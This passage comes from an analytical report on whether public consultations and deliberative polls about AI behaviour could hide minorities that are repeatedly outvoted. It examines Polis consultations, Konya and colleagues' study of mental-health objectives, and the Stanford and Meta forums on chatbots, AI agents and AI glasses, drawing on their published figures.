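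These results are good evidence that no large demographic group rejected the objectives, but weaker evidence about small groups. Konya and colleagues give a margin of error of 3 points for the lowest segment, which by the usual formula implies a segment of at least 120 people, or 40% of the voters. Either the margin doesn't apply to small segments, or the analysis didn't include any. A religion with 5% of the population would have had about 15 members among the 300 voters.

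A small bloc that cuts across demographic lines could also remain hidden. If 3% of voters rejected a set, that is about nine people. The overall percentages would look the same whether those nine or different people rejected the other sets.

The near-unanimity also depends on asking about objectives. An earlier process by Konya and others asked the public to vote on a policy for how a chatbot should handle mental health, and 76% supported it. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher in the later study because separating goals from predictions removed disagreements that weren't about values. That is plausible, but other differences between the two processes may also have contributed.

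The higher figure can mislead anyone looking for outvoted groups. In the earlier study, about a quarter of the public did not support the policy. In the later study, the public voted on the goals and the experts chose the behaviour, so someone who disliked the resulting rules had no chance to vote against them. The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each type of conversation and rated how each would affect each objective. A rule scored 1 if every expert thought it would help with every objective and −1 if they all thought it would do harm. The average was 0.35, so the experts expected the rules to help overall, but someone could support all of the goals and still reasonably object to a rule.

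Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process looks for shared goals and that future work could make room for conflicting ones. A simple start would be to follow the vote on goals with a vote on the rules, linking each participant's votes across the two. If the same people who accepted the goals then rejected rule after rule, the organisers would know that the agreement on goals had hidden a group that was repeatedly outvoted.

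### A larger Polis consultation about AI

*Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, an undated slide deck by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes a consultation that used Polis 2.0. They recruited more than 1,000 Americans and, unlike Anthropic and CIP, included race and ethnicity in their quotas. The sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. Participants cast 87,317 votes, an average of 77 each.

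Polis sorted participants into a group of 773 and a group of 273. Members of the larger group were more likely to be Democrats or independents, wanted many kinds of AI regulation and worried about AI's effect on humanity. Members of the smaller group were more often Republican, more optimistic about AI and a bit more worried about government overreach.

The smaller group is the most obvious candidate for a losing bloc in any of these processes. It had about 26% of the people in the two groups, so it would have lost whenever they voted as opposing blocs. But the two groups also agreed on many things, including labelling AI-generated posts, teaching children critical thinking and some regulation to prevent misuse. To find out whether the smaller group usually lost, an analyst would need to count each member's losses and compare them with the number expected by chance.

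The party difference between the two groups was only 12.7%, so a breakdown by party would be a poor substitute for a breakdown by group. For example, if Republicans made up 30% of the two groups combined and the gap was 12.7 percentage points, the larger group would have contained about twice as many Republicans as the smaller one.

Participants cast more votes each, but the vote matrix was no fuller. The organisers wrote about 150 seed statements and accepted around 1,000 from participants, so the average person voted on 7% of them. Two people who each voted on 77 random statements would have about five in common, hardly more than the four in Anthropic's experiment. Each statement received about 76 votes on average, and about 20 of those would have come from the smaller group. The margin of error on that group's view of a single statement would be about 22 points.

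Some participants may not be in either group. An average of 77 votes implies about 1,134 voters, but the two groups total 1,046. The remaining 90 or so people probably cast too few votes for Polis to place them. If they left early because they disliked the statements, the group results would overstate how content the public was.

Because nobody adopted any rules at the end of this consultation, an analyst would have to treat the majority's view on each statement as the outcome.

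### What each design could detect

| Process | Participants and votes | Results by group | Could detect | Could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP's constitution, as Huang and colleagues describe it | 1,002 people; 34 to 38 votes each | Two opinion groups; no demographic breakdown | People with high loss rates, from the public vote file; a bloc that lost on the four statements nearly everyone saw | Losses among people who failed the AI screening; whether the same people lose again later |
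| OpenAI and CIP's pilot, as Andresen describes it | No figures given | None given | With individual choices, people whose priorities ranked low | From the ranked list alone, any losing group |
| Objectives for mental health conversations, by Konya and colleagues | Two dialogues with about 300 people each | Lowest support across nine kinds of segment | A large demographic group that rejected the objectives | A small bloc, from the published percentages; people who disliked the experts' rules |
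| Polis 2.0 consultation, by Kroner Dale and colleagues | More than 1,000 people; 77 votes each | Two opinion groups, with their political leanings | With individual votes, whether the group of 273 usually disagreed with the majority | Losses on adopted rules, since there were none; a small group's view of a single statement |

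## What deliberative polls on AI found

A deliberative poll suits loss counting because everyone answers the same questions, once before the discussion and once after. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the poll covered 38 proposals and that few people answered "don't know". Two typical American participants would both have given an opinion on more than 30 of the same proposals, compared with about four in Anthropic's experiment.

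Participants rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), so the data show how strongly they felt, which agree-or-disagree votes can't. The surveys also recorded age, gender, education and chatbot use.

### Questions the organisers write

In exchange, participants cannot add their own proposals. They can raise a subject in their small group and send questions to a panel of experts, but the questionnaire stays the same.

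A forum on AI glasses, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran with Meta, shows how the choice of proposals can hide a minority's interests. One proposal would let the glasses process their surroundings continuously and determine automatically when to record. After discussion, 73% of American participants opposed it and 16% supported it. But participants liked the idea of continuous processing for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without granting permission every time. None of the published proposals included that exception. A blind participant who wanted it could only support the general proposal and be outvoted, or oppose it and be counted in the majority.

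Companies also influence the agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a later forum as gathering feedback on questions the AI industry was already considering. If a group's main concern hasn't occurred to the industry, the group may have a low loss rate simply because nobody asked about that concern.

### The forums so far

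| Forum | Countries | Participants | Control group | Proposals | Results by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | 1,108 | 38 | Gender, age, education and chatbot use, mostly in words |
| AI agents, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | About 1,000 | 19 | A summary finding on gender |
| AI agents, November 2025 | India, US | 503 | No figure in the announcement | No figure in the announcement | None in the announcement |
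| AI glasses, November 2025 | India, US | 550, including 319 Americans | Yes, but no size in the US report | 27 in the US tables | Some average ratings by education and by urban or rural residence |

The 2023 forum recruited participants from the polling company YouGov's opt-in panels. Only about 9% of the 16,344 people interviewed took part in the weekend discussion. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population, but weighting can't correct for people who stayed away because they expected to be outvoted.

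The clearest change in 2023 was in opinion on whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. Among Americans, support fell from 44% before the discussion to 34% afterwards, and opposition rose from 36% to 52%. The average rating fell by 0.97 points, compared with 0.37 in the control group, whose members answered both surveys without taking part in the discussion. The difference of about 0.6 points is the best estimate of the forum's effect.

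*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, published by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, summarises the 2024 forum. Participants wanted to actively choose whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) remember their preferences, and wanted agents to be open about the tasks they complete. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all five countries, by 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey.

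Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the first 2025 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if an agent had to get approval before finalising an action.

In the American part of the glasses forum, support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. Support for recording only when the user directs it rose from 73% to 86%.

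The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. A 5% minority would have had two or three members in the Colorado sample.

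### Whether the same subgroup kept losing

Some subgroup results offer clues about whether the same groups are persistently outvoted, which the averages for each proposal can't show. Before the 2023 discussion, Americans aged 45 and over differed significantly from younger Americans on almost every proposal. On romantic relationships with chatbots and a few related subjects, younger people were 20 to 40 percentage points more supportive.

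Those "percentage points" appear to be average ratings multiplied by ten. For example, Chang and colleagues put support for humanlike chatbots after discussion at 63% among Brazilian men and 49% among Brazilian women, but only 48% of all Brazilian participants were in favour, which is lower than both figures. The average Brazilian rating was 5.59 out of 10, which falls between the two figures when multiplied by ten.

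On that reading, neither American age group lost every time. The average rating was 4.40 for letting informed users do anything they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship. Under-45s made up about 47% of participants, so if they rated it 2 to 4 points higher than older people did, their average was between 5.5 and 6.5, meaning they supported it and lost. But the overall average was 5.35 for letting people use chatbots however they want within the law. The same gap would put the older group's average between 3.5 and 4.4, so they lost on that question.

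Chang and colleagues also found that Americans with the least education agreed less with almost every proposal. People who dislike most proposals still win whenever the majority rejects one, so lower agreement isn't the same as losing. The group was also only about 3% of 393 participants, or 11 people. In Spain, participants with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable chatbots, but there were only about four such participants.

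CDDRL reports that gender had no significant or consistent influence on ratings across the proposals in 2024. This is some evidence that women as a group weren't always on the losing side, but it doesn't cover religion, disability or groups defined by their opinions.

The glasses report has the most useful table. It gives average ratings by education for the seven proposals on which the groups differed significantly after discussion:

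| Proposal | Everyone | Less than high school | High school | Vocational or associate's degree | Bachelor's or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years, glasses always process and decide when to record | 2.43 | 0.84 | 3.06 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
| Companies decide on use in public | 3.18 | 1.10 | 4.05 | 2.81 | 3.05 |
| The same, once glasses are common | 3.01 | 1.15 | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.87 |
| Companies decide on use at work or school | 4.17 | 1.65 | 5.31 | 3.51 | 4.05 |
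| Companies decide on use in private | 2.14 | 0.84 | 3.09 | 1.51 | 2.15 |
| Governments decide on use in private | 2.33 | 2.01 | 3.22 | 1.29 | 2.53 |
| People decide for themselves at work or school | 5.55 | 5.65 | 6.68 | 4.85 | 4.84 |

If an average above 5 counts as support, high school graduates lost on one of the seven items, the one about companies deciding at work or school. The two more educated groups also lost once each, and people who hadn't finished high school never lost. This count comes from this report, not the lab.

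The high school group's one loss appeared during the forum. The group's average on that proposal rose from 4.77 to 5.31, while the average for all participants rose from 3.55 to 4.17. The two increases were similar, but only the group's average crossed the midpoint.

High school graduates also rated all seven proposals highest, including both letting people decide for themselves at work and letting companies decide for them. This may reflect a general habit of rating things highly more than a shared view about AI glasses. Someone with that habit will be outvoted whenever the majority rejects a proposal.

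One loss in seven is only a rough guide to how often the group lost overall, because the table leaves out proposals without significant differences. Some of those proposals had close results, so even a small gap between groups could have put one group on the losing side. A group's average can also be above 5 without most of its members being in favour. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also reports that no two education groups differed significantly when compared directly.

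A losing bloc could still exist among the American participants. After discussion, nine of the 27 proposals had between 15% and 20% support. These included letting the glasses' AI assistant set the rules in four settings, having no rules at work or school, and letting governments decide on private use. If the same people supported all nine, up to 48 of the 319 participants lost on every one of them. If support for each proposal was unrelated to support for the others, only about three participants would have supported five or more.

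The lab could settle this by counting how many of the nine proposals each person supported. The result would need some care to interpret, because the proposals involve only about five distinct ideas, and people who rate everything highly would also show up. But the count would take minutes and require no demographic data.

### What discussion does to a loss rate

During deliberation, a minority may persuade others, be persuaded or fall silent. A loss rate measured only at the end can't distinguish these outcomes, so an analyst should calculate it before and after deliberation, each time against the majority view at that point.

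If a group loses on 14 of 20 proposals before the discussion but only 8 afterwards, the analyst can look for the reason by comparing the group's first answers with the final majority positions. If that comparison gives 8 losses, the majority moved towards the group's views. If it gives 14, the group probably changed its mind. A figure in between suggests that both changed their views.

Silence is harder to detect. A participant who says nothing in the group but answers honestly on the private questionnaire will have the same loss rate as before, unless the others change their answers. Someone who changes their answers under pressure may look like someone the arguments convinced. The analyst could look for this by comparing loss rates with how much each person spoke, and by repeating the questions a few months later, when any social pressure has faded.

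The people who lost most on the first questionnaire will also tend to lose less on the second, because some were unlucky the first time. The control group shows how large this effect is. If the 50 heaviest losers among participants drop by 15 points and the equivalent people in the control group drop by 10, about 5 points of the participants' drop are due to the forum.

Discussion also gives people opinions they didn't have before. On glasses that automatically determine when to record, "don't know" answers fell from 13% to 4% after discussion, while opposition rose from 55% to 73%. Support hardly changed, falling from 18% to 16%. Opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one before discussion and by more than four to one afterward. A count of losses treats both defeats the same, so the size of the majority should appear next to it.

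### Whether groups drift towards the majority

Small groups may move towards whatever most of their members thought at the start, or defer to people with more education or status. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found evidence of the first. They put residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After the discussions, members of each group agreed more with each other and less with people from the other city.

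James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented deliberative polling and directs the Stanford lab, replies that his method is different because it mixes people with different views, gives them balanced briefing materials and asks for private answers instead of a group verdict.

Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022) also tested the objection directly in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They checked whether opinions within a group became more alike, became more extreme or moved towards those of socially advantaged members. They found no strong or routine pattern of any of these, only a faint tendency for opinions to become more alike.

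This is good evidence against a general drift, even though it comes from the method's own advocates. It is weaker evidence about persistently outvoted people, because an average across thousands of discussions could hide a few participants who gave way on every issue. The test for domination also concerns social advantage, so it wouldn't necessarily detect pressure on someone who is well educated but holds an unpopular view.

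Stanford's AI forums also use software instead of human moderators to manage the queue of speakers, prompt quiet members and step in when people are uncivil. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an automated moderator can produce some of the same effects as face-to-face polls. In the glasses forum, more than 90% of American participants agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. It would be useful to know whether those 20% were outvoted more often than the rest.

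In the 2023 results, American chatbot users and non-users generally moved slightly towards each other. But on whether chatbots may be offensive or humanlike, Germans aged 18 to 24 moved further from older Germans instead of conforming, even though they were only 7% of the German participants.

### A minority in every country

The lab treats each country as a separate deliberation, which makes sense because people discussed the proposals in separate national groups. But a group can then be too small to report on in any of the countries. If 5% of the participants in the 2024 forum were deaf, each country would have had about nine deaf participants. The five countries together would have had 44, enough for a rough estimate of their average loss rate.

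An analyst could pool the national samples without treating them as one electorate by calculating each person's excess loss rate against the majority in their own country, then averaging those rates across countries. Separate samples also provide a check on the result. If deaf participants were equally likely to lose more or less often than average in each country, they would lose more often than average in all five only about 3% of the time.

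Pooling people across countries works for a trait that means roughly the same thing everywhere. It works less well for religion. Muslims, for example, are a minority in India but a large majority in Turkey and Saudi Arabia, so pooling them would mix people who are usually outvoted with people who usually win.

Reporting by country has the opposite effect on a national majority. A German majority might win in the German results but lose if Meta adopted one rule for all four countries. Chang and colleagues report both support and opposition for 26 questions, so we can count how often this would have happened. The count, also this reference's own, gives each country equal weight and treats the more popular side as the winner.

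After discussion, the four countries were on the same side on 24 of the 26 questions. Germany was alone on the other two, and no other country lost any. Germany had also lost twice before the discussion, but not on the same two questions:

| Proposal | Germany before | Other three before | Germany after | Other three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use people's online activity to personalise chats | 33% for, 49% against | 58% for, 25% against | 32% for, 50% against | 56% for, 27% against |
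| Let assistant chatbots give answers some find offensive | 33% for, 43% against | 42% for, 36% against | 33% for, 45% against | 39% for, 41% against |
| Make chatbots humanlike | 42% for, 37% against | 42% for, 36% against | 40% for, 45% against | 48% for, 35% against |

German participants went from the losing side to the winning side on offensive answers because opinion shifted in the other countries. The Germans can't have persuaded them, since the countries held separate discussions. German opinion turned against humanlike chatbots while support grew elsewhere, although the German result was close enough to be due to chance.

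Only the disagreement about online activity was both clear and lasting. Germans were much less willing than people in the other three countries to let chatbots use this data by default. If the user gave permission, majorities in all four countries accepted it, including 58% of Germans.
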